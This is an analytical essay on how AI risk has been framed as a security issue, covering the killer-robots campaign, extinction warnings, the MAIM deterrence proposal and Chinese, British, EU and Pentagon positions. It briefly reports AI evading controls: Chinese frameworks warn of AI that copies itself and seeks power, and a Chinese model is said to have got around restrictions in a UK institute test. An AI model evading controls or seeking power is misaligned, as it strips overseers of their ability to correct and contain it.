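Non-governmental organizations formed the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in October 2012, modeling it on earlier campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. They wanted states to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army had them. They argue mainly on moral grounds that nobody should hand decisions about life and death to a machine. They and their allies added security arguments, warning that such weapons could set off an arms race, reach terrorists or let a few people kill a great many others.

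*When stigmatization does not work* (Solovyeva and Hynek, 2023) describes how campaigners sought a ban on killer robots. Human Rights Watch supplied legal analysis. More than 4,500 AI and robotics researchers signed a 2015 open letter calling for a ban, and in 2017 the heads of over a hundred companies, including Elon Musk, signed another. Campaigners also cited a poll in which 61 percent of respondents across 26 countries opposed killer robots. By 2019, 29 states had called for a ban, but none of them led the development of these weapons. China proposed banning their use but not their development.

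In 2017 Russell thought that he and his allies were still failing to explain what they feared. A senior Defense Department official had assured him that autonomous weapons would not take over the world like Skynet, the rogue computer system in the *Terminator* films, but Russell was not worried about that. In an interview with Crowder (2017) for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, he says he wrote a one-page outline for a film, which FLI then paid to produce. In the film, *Slaughterbots*, which runs under eight minutes, a chief executive shows off a tiny drone that recognizes faces and carries an explosive charge, and disaster follows. Russell and FLI screened it in Geneva that November at a campaign event during United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, according to Common Dreams (2017). The Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal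 AI Unless UN Acts* (2021) puts the original film's views at more than 70 million.

Russell argues that someone attacking with a few dozen drones may as well use human pilots, who are better at it, but someone attacking with tens of thousands can't find enough pilots and needs autonomy. Weapons that need no operator therefore become weapons of mass destruction when someone buys enough of them. He thinks a treaty would help by limiting mass production, even though small groups could still build such drones at home. Anyone can look up the recipe for a chemical weapon, but the Chemical Weapons Convention stops companies from making such weapons in bulk.

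Some viewers called the film scaremongering. One contributor to The Conversation's *Should we fear the rise of drone assassins* pointed out in response that the component technologies already existed. When FLI released a sequel in 2021, Jones (2021) acknowledged in *Special Newsletter* that critics had found the first scenario unrealistic. Russell had told Crowder that a wartime crash program could build the weapon in less than two years, a claim that is hard to test because there may be no such program.

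The wars since then support part of the warning. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports a UN finding that drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, though people still control them remotely. Small drones have become a cheap way to kill civilians, as the film suggested, but without the autonomy that Russell thought would make them so deadly.

### Did the campaign frighten people too much?

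Solovyeva and Hynek, who don't object to the campaign's ethics or to a ban, ask why ten years of work had produced no treaty when campaigns against landmines, cluster munitions and blinding lasers had each succeeded faster. Their answer is *over-securitization*, which they define as manipulating knowledge about a problem, deliberately or not, until it looks far more urgent than it would in a debate among experts. The definition is close to threat inflation, but they add that a campaign can fail to get its ban because it has won more supporters and spread more fear.

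They describe two mechanisms. The first, *hybridization*, occurs when many kinds of people take up a message. Scientists, officials, companies, journalists and children's groups joined in, the line between expert and activist blurred, and the campaign lost control of what "killer robot" meant. Human Rights Watch defines it as a weapon that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, which is broad enough to include the batteries that shoot down incoming missiles. Amnesty International's definition covers only weapons that attack people. Supporters also disagreed about whether such weapons needed AI and whether they existed yet.

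Campaigners still give different accounts of whether killer robots have already been used. The Stop Killer Robots campaign's undated *Frequently asked questions* page says there are no verified reports of weapons choosing and attacking targets without human approval. But *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that campaigners say killer robots have already been tested or used in Ukraine and Gaza. The accounts differ partly because the facts are hard to get. UN experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The manufacturer denies that the drone attacks without a person in the loop, and it is hard for an outsider to establish afterward which mode it was in.

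*Grafting* means attaching a new cause to something people already fear or forbid. The term comes from Richard Price, who showed how opponents of landmines drew on the taboo against chemical weapons. Campaigners against killer robots linked their cause to weapons of mass destruction, to racial and gender bias in algorithms, to Stephen Hawking's and Musk's fears about AI in general, and to the 1995 ban on blinding lasers. Journalists linked it to *The Terminator*. Each link brought in new supporters but also gave opponents something to dispute. The comparison with blinding lasers was open to challenge because those lasers have one well-defined effect, while the United States could argue that autonomous weapons might strike more accurately and spare civilians. Christopher Ford, an American official, mocked the "Skynet" imagery in 2020 and asked who wouldn't oppose killer robots if that was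 what the term meant.

The campaign had rejected the Terminator image from the start. Its 2013 launch statement quoted one of its founders, the roboticist Noel Sharkey, as saying that killer robots are not self-willed Terminators. Russell says he tried to talk journalists out of using the picture and "failed miserably". Solovyeva and Hynek report both efforts and mostly blame the media, but the campaign itself chose the name "killer robots".

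The campaign's position on its website answers much of the criticism, though without mentioning the article. The campaign now asks for a treaty that mixes prohibitions with regulation "rather than a full 'ban'". The treaty would prohibit weapons that target people and weapons that nobody can meaningfully control. It would set rules for other autonomous weapons on predictability and on how long and where they may operate. The campaign also separates autonomous weapons from software that only recommends targets, such as the American Project Maven, which it criticizes but would leave out of the treaty. It responds to the argument that robots would be more precise by saying that people once made similar claims for landmines and cluster munitions.

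### Geneva, November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus. The UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross had called for a treaty by 2026. At a conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, the members agreed only to keep working on an unspecified "instrument", with a report due in 2028.

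Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, who favors a treaty, followed the text as it shrank:

| When | What the draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, with the support of a clear majority |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiating a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Friday night | An instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
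| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiating an instrument by consensus, "including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 a.m. | "Elaborating" an instrument, with the prohibitions gone |

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and rejected the word "negotiate". The United States proposed five years of talks about optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria, they said, conceded at the end because they feared leaving with nothing. One campaigner called the result a "nothing burger".

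These talks fit the over-securitization argument badly. The campaign had already dropped its demand for a full ban and tightened its definition, and most of the states supported binding rules. The consensus rule, which lets any member refuse, stopped them. Solovyeva and Hynek point out that Russia and China complained about vague definitions in 2017 and 2018, but a government that wants to keep a weapon will use whatever argument is available. The landmine campaign was at least as much of a hybrid, with more than a thousand member groups. It won in 1997 because friendly governments left the consensus forum and wrote a treaty without the United States, Russia or China. Solovyeva and Hynek would answer that autonomous weapons are more complex than landmines. That may be right, but then the weapon's complexity explains more of the outcome than excessive fear does.

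The enabling audience was the small group of states that develop these weapons. Frightening the general public puts little pressure on the Russian government. Løvold concludes that states wanting a treaty must now negotiate it elsewhere, as the opponents of landmines did. In 2017 Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years below even, and his caution was evidently justified.

### What a sentence about extinction could buy

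Campaigners concerned with AI in general also began with a specific demand. In March 2023 FLI published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk signed it, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not, and no laboratory stopped. Two months later all three heads signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI.

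The sentence's drafters left out any remedy, so the people who ran the leading companies could sign it and go on as before. Their signatures made the warning much harder to dismiss as the worry of outsiders. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) trace what happened next. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning in a speech to the European Parliament. The Center for AI Safety then helped to draft a California bill, SB 1047, which would have required safety tests and made developers liable for catastrophic harm. The sentence had given its drafters enough standing to propose specific rules, but the companies' support mostly fell away when they did.

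Bareis and colleagues count the influence of Musk, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen in Washington as a victory for the existential-risk agenda. This is doubtful, because Andreessen, a venture capitalist, has called fears of killer AI irrational and campaigned against the rules proposed by people who have those fears.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety kept the focus on humanity but tried to reach governments through scientists. The first meetings, which began in England in October 2023, included Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. In Beijing the following March, participants recalled that contacts between scientists had helped to avert nuclear war, and proposed "red lines" for AI. For example, no system should help people build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. In Venice that September, they asked states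 to prepare jointly for emergencies and to fund research on verifying one another's promises. These are arms control tools, but the statements do not present any country as an enemy, which would have made it hard to get both Chinese and Western scientists to sign.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks and treat it mainly as a problem of relations between states. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had already made a national security case for building superintelligence in a widely read 2024 essay.

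Their central proposal is "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a deliberate echo of the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning goes like this:

1. A state that gets superintelligence alone endangers its rivals whether or not the project succeeds. If it controls the system, it may be able to dominate them. If it loses control, they suffer along with everyone else.
2. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project before they know which of these will happen.
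3. They also have the means. They can spy on the project, then damage it covertly, for instance by corrupting a training run. If that fails, they can attack it openly with cyberweapons or, at worst, bomb the data centers and power plants.
4. A government that expects this response has little to gain from a dash for superintelligence, so it holds back.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang claim that the great powers are already in this situation. They want governments to make it more stable by spelling out which steps would follow which provocations, and by building large data centers away from cities so that an attack on one would not kill thousands of people. The other two parts of the strategy are nonproliferation and competitiveness. Nonproliferation includes tracking AI chips and guarding models against theft by terrorists, and competitiveness includes making more chips and drones at home.

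In the 2023 sentence, the referent object was humanity. In the proposal two years later, it was mainly the security of the state, and loss of control was one of several reasons for states to threaten each other. The new language suited officials whose job is to think about rivals. Four months before the proposal, the US-China commission had recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang used the same vocabulary of national security to oppose one, arguing that China would notice it and might sabotage it or race to match it.

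MAIM depends on conditions that nuclear deterrence does not need. A missile launch is visible and unambiguous, whereas progress toward superintelligence happens inside buildings that also run ordinary services. Rivals would have to agree, at least roughly, on how much progress is too much, notice it in time, and be able to do lasting damage, even though a developer can copy a model to another site or spread its training across several. If a government is unsure about any of these, it may strike too early or not at all. Hendrycks and his co-authors reply that frontier projects are large, conspicuous and full of people whom spies can recruit. That is true of today's data centers, but it does little to establish where the threshold for an attack should lie.

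### Back to humanity

Campaigners kept using their older language alongside that of national security. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has strong public support and scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton signed it, as did political opponents such as Steve Bannon and several Democrats.

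Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 brought the warning to far more people, including the Pentagon official who dismissed it as a "doom loop". Coxon named the companies he held responsible and gave a rough date, neither of which appeared in the 2023 sentence. *AISN #81*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter for that month, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk. Senior employees rarely say in public that their own industry has such a high chance of killing everybody, and Hubinger's remark shows that Coxon's worry was not confined to people who had left.

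The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, in the magazine Reason, objected that the bill would cover systems people already use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. In early December, Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech, Newsweek reported.

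This is a complete securitizing move by the theory's 1998 definition, with a deadly threat, an emergency and drastic measures. It still needs an audience to accept it, and Congress has not passed the bill. The measures are unusual because Sanders wants to use emergency language to restrain an industry through an ordinary statute, while the theory's examples are mostly of governments freeing themselves from restraint. Wæver's fear that those in power would abuse the security label still applies, because a department with authority to stop AI research would have a great deal of power.

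### Who profits from a warning?

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published in June 2023, Andreessen accused the AI industry of attempting regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules meant to restrain them to their own advantage. He drew an analogy to Prohibition, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers profited from. In this analogy, the bootleggers are AI chief executives who want licensing rules that would keep out smaller competitors.

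Some evidence supports the charge that AI companies call for regulation to burden their rivals. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. A month later Time revealed that OpenAI had been lobbying the European Union to weaken its AI law. Musk signed the letter calling for a pause in the same month that he registered a new AI company, xAI. But Altman later abandoned the licensing idea, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The response to SB 1047 is stronger evidence against the charge. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it spared most start-ups, and it should have appealed to any large company hoping to burden its rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. Anthropic cautiously favored the amended version, and Musk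 supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Andreessen also has a financial interest, since his firm invests in AI companies. In 2025 it joined OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in backing a political fund of more than $100 million to fight strict AI laws. If the money behind warnings about AI is a reason to distrust them, the same applies to reassurances.

The campaign groups depend on a few rich donors, most of whom made their fortunes in technology. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI coins that FLI valued at about $665 million. Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, granted the Center for AI Safety more than $10 million in 2022 and 2023. Some donors also own shares in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz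 and Schmidt took part. Where campaigners treat Anthropic more gently than its competitors, these ties are a good reason to ask why. But they don't explain demands such as a pause or a prohibition well, because those would reduce the value of the donors' shares.

Other critics think that talk of extinction is advertising, since a product that could end the world must be very powerful. Bareis and colleagues cite the historian David Brock's term "wishful worries", meaning problems that it would be nice to have. The criticism is more convincing when the warning is that whoever builds AI first will dominate the world, because that appeals to investors and generals. Wang's company announced a Pentagon contract for AI planning software in the same week that *Superintelligence Strategy* came out. The criticism is less convincing when a company warns that it may be unable to control its own product,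 because that could put off customers and be used against the company in a lawsuit.

Hendrycks faced a more specific version of the complaint. While his organization was promoting SB 1047, he held a stake in Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems for safety and could have gained customers from the law. This was a real conflict of interest. He was right to give up the stake, but he did so only after opponents pointed out the conflict in 2024.

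### Do distant dangers crowd out present ones?

Academics make the charge of distraction most often. When FLI published its letter in 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it ignored harms that AI companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power. Bareis and colleagues make a similar argument based on a review of 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. They found many bold claims with little support and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. They conclude that this kind of speculation harms efforts to regulate AI now.

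Their review shows what those papers leave out, but it does not show that readers or legislators lost interest in present harms as a result. It also excludes blogs, books and commentaries, where they say most of the debate takes place. Evidence about distraction also cannot settle whether the warnings are true.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested how warnings of AI catastrophe affect the public. In three online experiments, 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, about its immediate harms or about its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained the greater concern.

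The experiments are evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that the public has a fixed supply of worry. They don't cover legislators, who can hold only so many hearings, or foundations, which have to choose between causes because their budgets are limited. A headline in a survey is also a weak imitation of years of campaigning. To show distraction among policymakers, critics would need a case in which officials dropped a rule on, say, biased hiring software because they were busy with extinction risk. Bareis and colleagues cite critics who believe that bills like SB 1047 have steered the American debate in this way, but that belief doesn't establish such a case. Some rules would also serve both purposes. Requiring developers to test their models and report the results helps against both discrimination and catastrophe, provided that the tests cover both.

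Many of the people who give these warnings have given something up to do so. Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he believed that refusing would cost him shares worth about 85 percent of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares back, but he could not have known that when he refused, so his choice is good evidence that he meant what he said. It is much weaker evidence that he was right about AI, because people also make sacrifices for beliefs that turn out to be wrong.

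## Do governments outside the United States do the same?

Governments outside the United States share the Pentagon's fear of falling behind, but it takes different forms. China's leaders worry about the Communist Party's hold on power, and Chinese regulators write about loss of control more openly than the Pentagon does. Britain added the word "security" to the name of its AI testing institute but kept most of the institute's work the same. In the European Union, concern about dependence on foreign suppliers, many of them American, shapes military spending on AI.

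### What "security" covers in Beijing

The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an official can use it when discussing either faulty software or foreign spies. Xi Jinping's "holistic national security concept", introduced in 2014, covers the economy, culture, technology and many other areas, with political security as its foundation. Political security means protecting the rule of the Communist Party and the socialist system. The National Security Law of 2015 lists the state's political power first among the things to protect, ahead of sovereignty and territory. Under this definition, a chatbot that helps people criticize the Party is a security problem even if it works as its makers intended.

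Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argues that the central government securitizes AI to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. This audience is unusual for the theory because Chinese leaders need it to invest, do research and comply, but hardly need its permission as Blair needed Parliament's. Zeng traces the appeal of security language to old anxieties about technology, concern for regime security and tension between great powers. He also thinks it could backfire, because an inward-looking, nationalist turn could damage China's AI industry.

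Zeng (2025) later reported in *International Affairs* that American success in AI has become a primary source of anxiety among Chinese strategists, who admire it and talk more of catching up than of overtaking. Meanwhile, American commissioners were warning Congress that China might soon take the lead. Another later article, *ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025), describes Chinese fears that the American chatbot endangered ideology and the regime as well as China's competitive position.

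### The minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, who runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence and secret police agency, published an essay on AI on September 13, 2026. It appeared in the magazine of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. His list of risks, which the financial site 金融界 carried in *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), runs in this order:

1. "Hostile forces" use deepfakes, generated text and automated accounts to spread political rumors and stir up conflict.
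2. AI makes cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Chen's examples are two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign spies collect more data, and careless Chinese users feed sensitive material to foreign AI products.
4. Certain countries use "national security" as a pretext for export controls and sanctions lists that hold others back.
5. Opaque algorithms, poisoned data and unclear liability disrupt the governing of society.
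6. War changes, and whoever has the algorithms that see, judge and strike most precisely gains the initiative.

Most of this is threat-based framing, which attributes the harm to hostile forces, spies and unfriendly governments. None of the six headings covers AI that escapes its operators. Chen wrote that the first risk directly threatens "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Martin notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either American model against China.

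China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen asked for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. The business outlet Caixin (财新网), in *国安部长陈一新撰文谈人工智能治理* (2026), connects his proposals to the part of the new five-year plan on modernizing the national security system. His own ministry would presumably gain influence from that. But the second risk on his list also has support from the Pentagon's Emil Michael, who had no interest in helping Chen make his case and had complained about Mythos as a "cyber weapon" three months earlier.

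### Loss of control as a regulator's problem

Chinese regulators had been writing about AI that escapes human control for two years by then. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces the idea through successive official texts. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration oversaw an AI safety framework whose drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden "leap" in intelligence and a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, notes that the latest framework warns that AI may show a self-accelerating trend.

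Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI should "always remain under human control". Two months earlier, regulators had issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over agents' decisions. On November 3, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to the news site ifeng.

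This is risk-based framing. The framework's drafters described a possible harm without naming a culprit, and officials responded with standards and duties for developers, none of which requires an emergency. This framing did not make Beijing receptive to a slowdown. *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports both positions, and the state newspaper Global Times called Anthropic's appeal for slower development a "Cold War" tactic. The Pentagon's AI chief also used Cold War language when he rejected a slowdown that same month.

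### Human survival in the Party's journal

The strongest Chinese statement came on November 16, 2026, in an essay bylined Qing Yuan in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; 青原, 2026) says that frontier models "already show signs of breaking free from human constraints". It adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations, and major risks to human survival could even arise.

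The referent object in this warning is humanity, as it was in the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023. Unlike that statement, the warning is part of a long argument about other things, and follows passages on deepfakes, automated attacks on city water and power systems, and military algorithms that could misjudge a crisis. Qing Yuan then turns to inequality, citing World Bank figures that a few developed countries hold 87 percent of large models and 91 percent of the industry's venture capital.

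Qing Yuan also accuses "individual countries" of *fan anquanhua*, or stretching security to cover everything, and cites their repeated export controls. This is close to Wæver's 1995 complaint about the word "security". The essay therefore combines a macrosecuritizing claim about human survival with an attempt to desecuritize the trade in AI technology. The two can be consistent, since a danger to everyone may call for cooperation, which export controls hinder. Both positions also suit a government that wants American chips.

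Qing Yuan wants "red lines" that nobody may cross, early-warning and emergency systems, computing power and training for poorer countries, and a larger role for the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization, which opened in Shanghai this year. The essay opposes a single regulatory model for all countries and does not call for slowing development. Because full agreement is not achievable, it recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on these subjects may build trust, but it would do very little about a model that has already escaped human control.

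The passage's significance is disputed. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The journal's website, 求是网, reprinted the passage on November 27 in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), which suggests that the editors stood by it. Appeals to humanity also have a long history in Chinese diplomacy. The book *Chinese Macrosecuritization* covers such language in debates about the Cold War, nuclear weapons and the climate.

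### A new name in London

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test the most capable models. On February 14, 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced its new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, listed the dangers as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Kyle said he wanted to protect citizens from people who would turn AI against Britain's institutions, democratic values and way of life.

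Some of the remit did change. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and closer ties to the defense ministry's laboratory. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, although its founding plans had included societal harms such as bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected to that omission.

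Kyle nevertheless insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and he was largely right about its work on the gravest risks. It stayed in the technology ministry and kept testing models with the consent of the companies that make them. The announcement gave it no power to compel those companies. Loss of control stayed on its research agenda, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions in one of the institute's test environments. Reuters treated this as a sign that Chinese models, like American ones, could evade controls. Most warnings about criminals and spies using AI in cyberattacks come from the National Cyber Security Centre, a separate body.

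The timing of the new name suggests that Britain probably wanted to stay in step with the United States. Three days before Kyle spoke, the American vice president, JD Vance, had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". Both countries declined to sign the summit's declaration, and that June the American government took the word "safety" out of the name of its own institute. The British institute's chairman, Ian Hogarth, said that it had focused on security from the start. If Britain did want to stay in step, the new name protected work on extreme risks by describing it in words that an ally liked. The change was not much of a securitizing move, because Kyle asked for no extraordinary measures.

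### Europe's fear of the off switch

Katja Bego's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), a paper for the British policy institute Chatham House, describes the market that rearmament is creating. It puts EU defense spending in 2025 at about €381 billion, nearly double the level of a decade earlier. A growing share goes to new technology, including AI, but the paper gives no separate figure for AI. By some estimates, venture capital for "dual-use" AI, which has civilian and military uses, rose by about 80 percent in the EU between 2024 and 2025. Investment in defense technology in the United States is still about three times that of the European NATO countries combined.

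These governments mostly present AI as a remedy. Bego writes that they treat military AI as a "silver bullet" for shortages of soldiers, time and money. They also hope it will create jobs and exports, which British ministers call the "defence dividend". The danger they name is relying on others for a technology they can't do without, and their answer is "sovereign AI", built or at least controlled at home. Bego expects this to help smaller countries compete, but also to produce incompatible systems and more distrust. She calls the resulting market "securitized", meaning closely tied to defense and national security, a looser sense than the word has in securitization theory.

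A European arms program from May 2025 comes closer to the strict sense. EU governments created a fund called SAFE to lend €150 billion for joint purchases, including AI. Components from anywhere other than the EU and a few partner countries may make up no more than 35 percent of the cost. For AI and other advanced systems, the supplier must also be able to alter the design without another country's permission. The governments adopted the plan under a treaty article meant for severe economic difficulties. This let them bypass a vote of the European Parliament, which sued. The measure was extraordinary, but the governments justified it by the threat from Russia, and AI was only one of the things the loans covered.

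The EU deals with the dangers of AI itself in a different body of law. Its AI Act of 2024 does not apply to systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. The 2025 code of practice for developers of the most capable models lists loss of control as a risk they must assess. Bego leaves artificial general intelligence out of her paper, so the paper can't show whether European defense planners worry about it too.

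### Institutions and rivalry

| | Danger | What is protected | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese security minister, 2026 | Hostile forces, spies, American models and export controls | Party rule, infrastructure | A national system of AI risk control |
| Chinese internet regulator, 2024–26 | Many risks, including AI that seeks power | Human control | Duties and standards for developers |
| *Qiushi* essay, 2026 | Misuse, inequality, export controls, AI beyond human control | Humanity, poorer countries' development | Global rules and aid |
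| British institute, 2025 | Weapons, cyberattacks, crime | Citizens and institutions | Companies' cooperation with tests |
| EU defense programs, 2025–26 | Russia, foreign suppliers | Strategic autonomy | Loans, local purchasing |

Institutions seem to explain most of the differences *within* each government. Chen, China's spy chief, wrote about enemies, while the Chinese regulators wrote about faults, even though both faced the same American rival under the same leader and Chen published in the regulator's magazine. In Europe the division is partly legal, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. China's one-party system also explains why political security comes first there. Kyle promised to defend British institutions too, but a rumor about the governing party doesn't threaten Britain's constitution.

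Rivalry better explains the differences between governments. The leading country fears losing its lead, and countries that depend on it fear being cut off. Chen's complaint about export controls and Europe's rules on foreign designs both respond to American control of key technology. President Trump's order that no supplier be able to switch off the military's AI shows that the United States also fears being cut off, though its suppliers are mostly American. Changes in relative position also matter. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing's balance between control and growth has shifted in cycles with its view of its own technological and economic strength. The British case fits neither explanation well, because the pressure seems to have come from an ally.

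### The limits of translation

Translation can change how strong a warning seems. The phrase *zhineng baofa* in *Qiushi* can mean "intelligence explosion", which in English usually implies AI that rapidly improves itself. jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it as the looser "intelligence burst". The sentence about human survival is alarming on either reading, but the first would put its author's views much closer to those of the American campaigners.

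What a report selects from a text matters as much as how it words it. China Daily's English report on Chen's essay opens with the "healthy and orderly development" of AI, while his own list opens with hostile forces, so the minister would seem milder to foreigners who read only the English version. Official texts also differ in authority. A speech by Xi guides every official, whereas an essay in *Qiushi* mainly shows what the Party is willing to have said in its name. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), an interview in which the scientist Zeng Yi discusses AI that people could not control, carries a note that the views may not be the newspaper's own.

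These texts are good evidence of which dangers Chinese officials will name in public and whom they ask to act, but poor evidence of what the leadership believes, partly because they seldom contain open dissent of the kind that exposed the missile gap. The biggest gap is in military sources, since the People's Liberation Army publishes nothing comparable to the Pentagon's AI strategies. The comparison is therefore between American defense officials and Chinese regulators and Party writers, and regulators would probably sound more cautious than generals in any country.

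## Has the framing won money and public support?

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a little-known office that develops drones and other weapons that can operate with little or no human control. The office had received about $226 million for the fiscal year then under way. In securitization theory, Congress is the enabling audience, because the Pentagon can't spend the money without its agreement. The public is also an audience, whose support is helpful but not strictly necessary. By the midterm elections in November, most members of Congress who had spoken on the subject accepted that rivals and their drones were a serious threat, but House appropriators had offered DAWG less than 2 percent of the amount requested.

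### A 24,000 percent increase

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) says this appears to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office. The increase is about 24,000 percent, but that figure exaggerates the change because part of it comes from putting many existing activities under one heading. DAWG had absorbed Replicator, a Biden-era program to buy thousands of cheap drones, mainly for the Pacific. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that nearly all of the new money was "for all unmanned efforts", including purchases, training and maintenance.

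A better baseline is the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, a figure given in DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The 2027 request is about four times that, if the two categories roughly match. DAWG would also have up to five years to spend most of the money. Spending it evenly over that time would come to less than $11 billion a year, though the group might well spend it faster.

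The source of the money mattered more than the percentage. The Pentagon put only $1 billion of the request in its base budget, which Congress handles through the yearly spending bills. It requested the other $53.6 billion through a future reconciliation bill, a kind of budget bill that the Senate can pass by a simple majority instead of the usual sixty votes. Congress first used this procedure for defense appropriations in 2025. In Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), Jules Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, gave three reasons for the choice: the department would have more flexibility about when to commit the funds, it wanted a one-time boost, and the technology was changing quickly.

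Reconciliation lets a majority avoid bargaining with the minority, but it is at most a mild form of extraordinary measure, since both parties have used it for taxes and health care. Using it also tied the drone funding to a $350 billion package that included missile defense and munitions, so DAWG could lose its money for reasons unrelated to drones.

### What officials told Congress

Marks (2026), the general who directs DAWG, told the Senate Armed Services Committee on March 5 that America's adversaries were investing heavily in autonomous weapons and fielding them at a speed that "demands an immediate and sustained response". His main example was Rubicon, a Russian unit that uses drones to hunt artillery and supply points behind the Ukrainian front. When the Pentagon presented its budget in April, Lieutenant General Steven Whitney also cited Ukraine, where drones fight other drones "at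 cost and scale".

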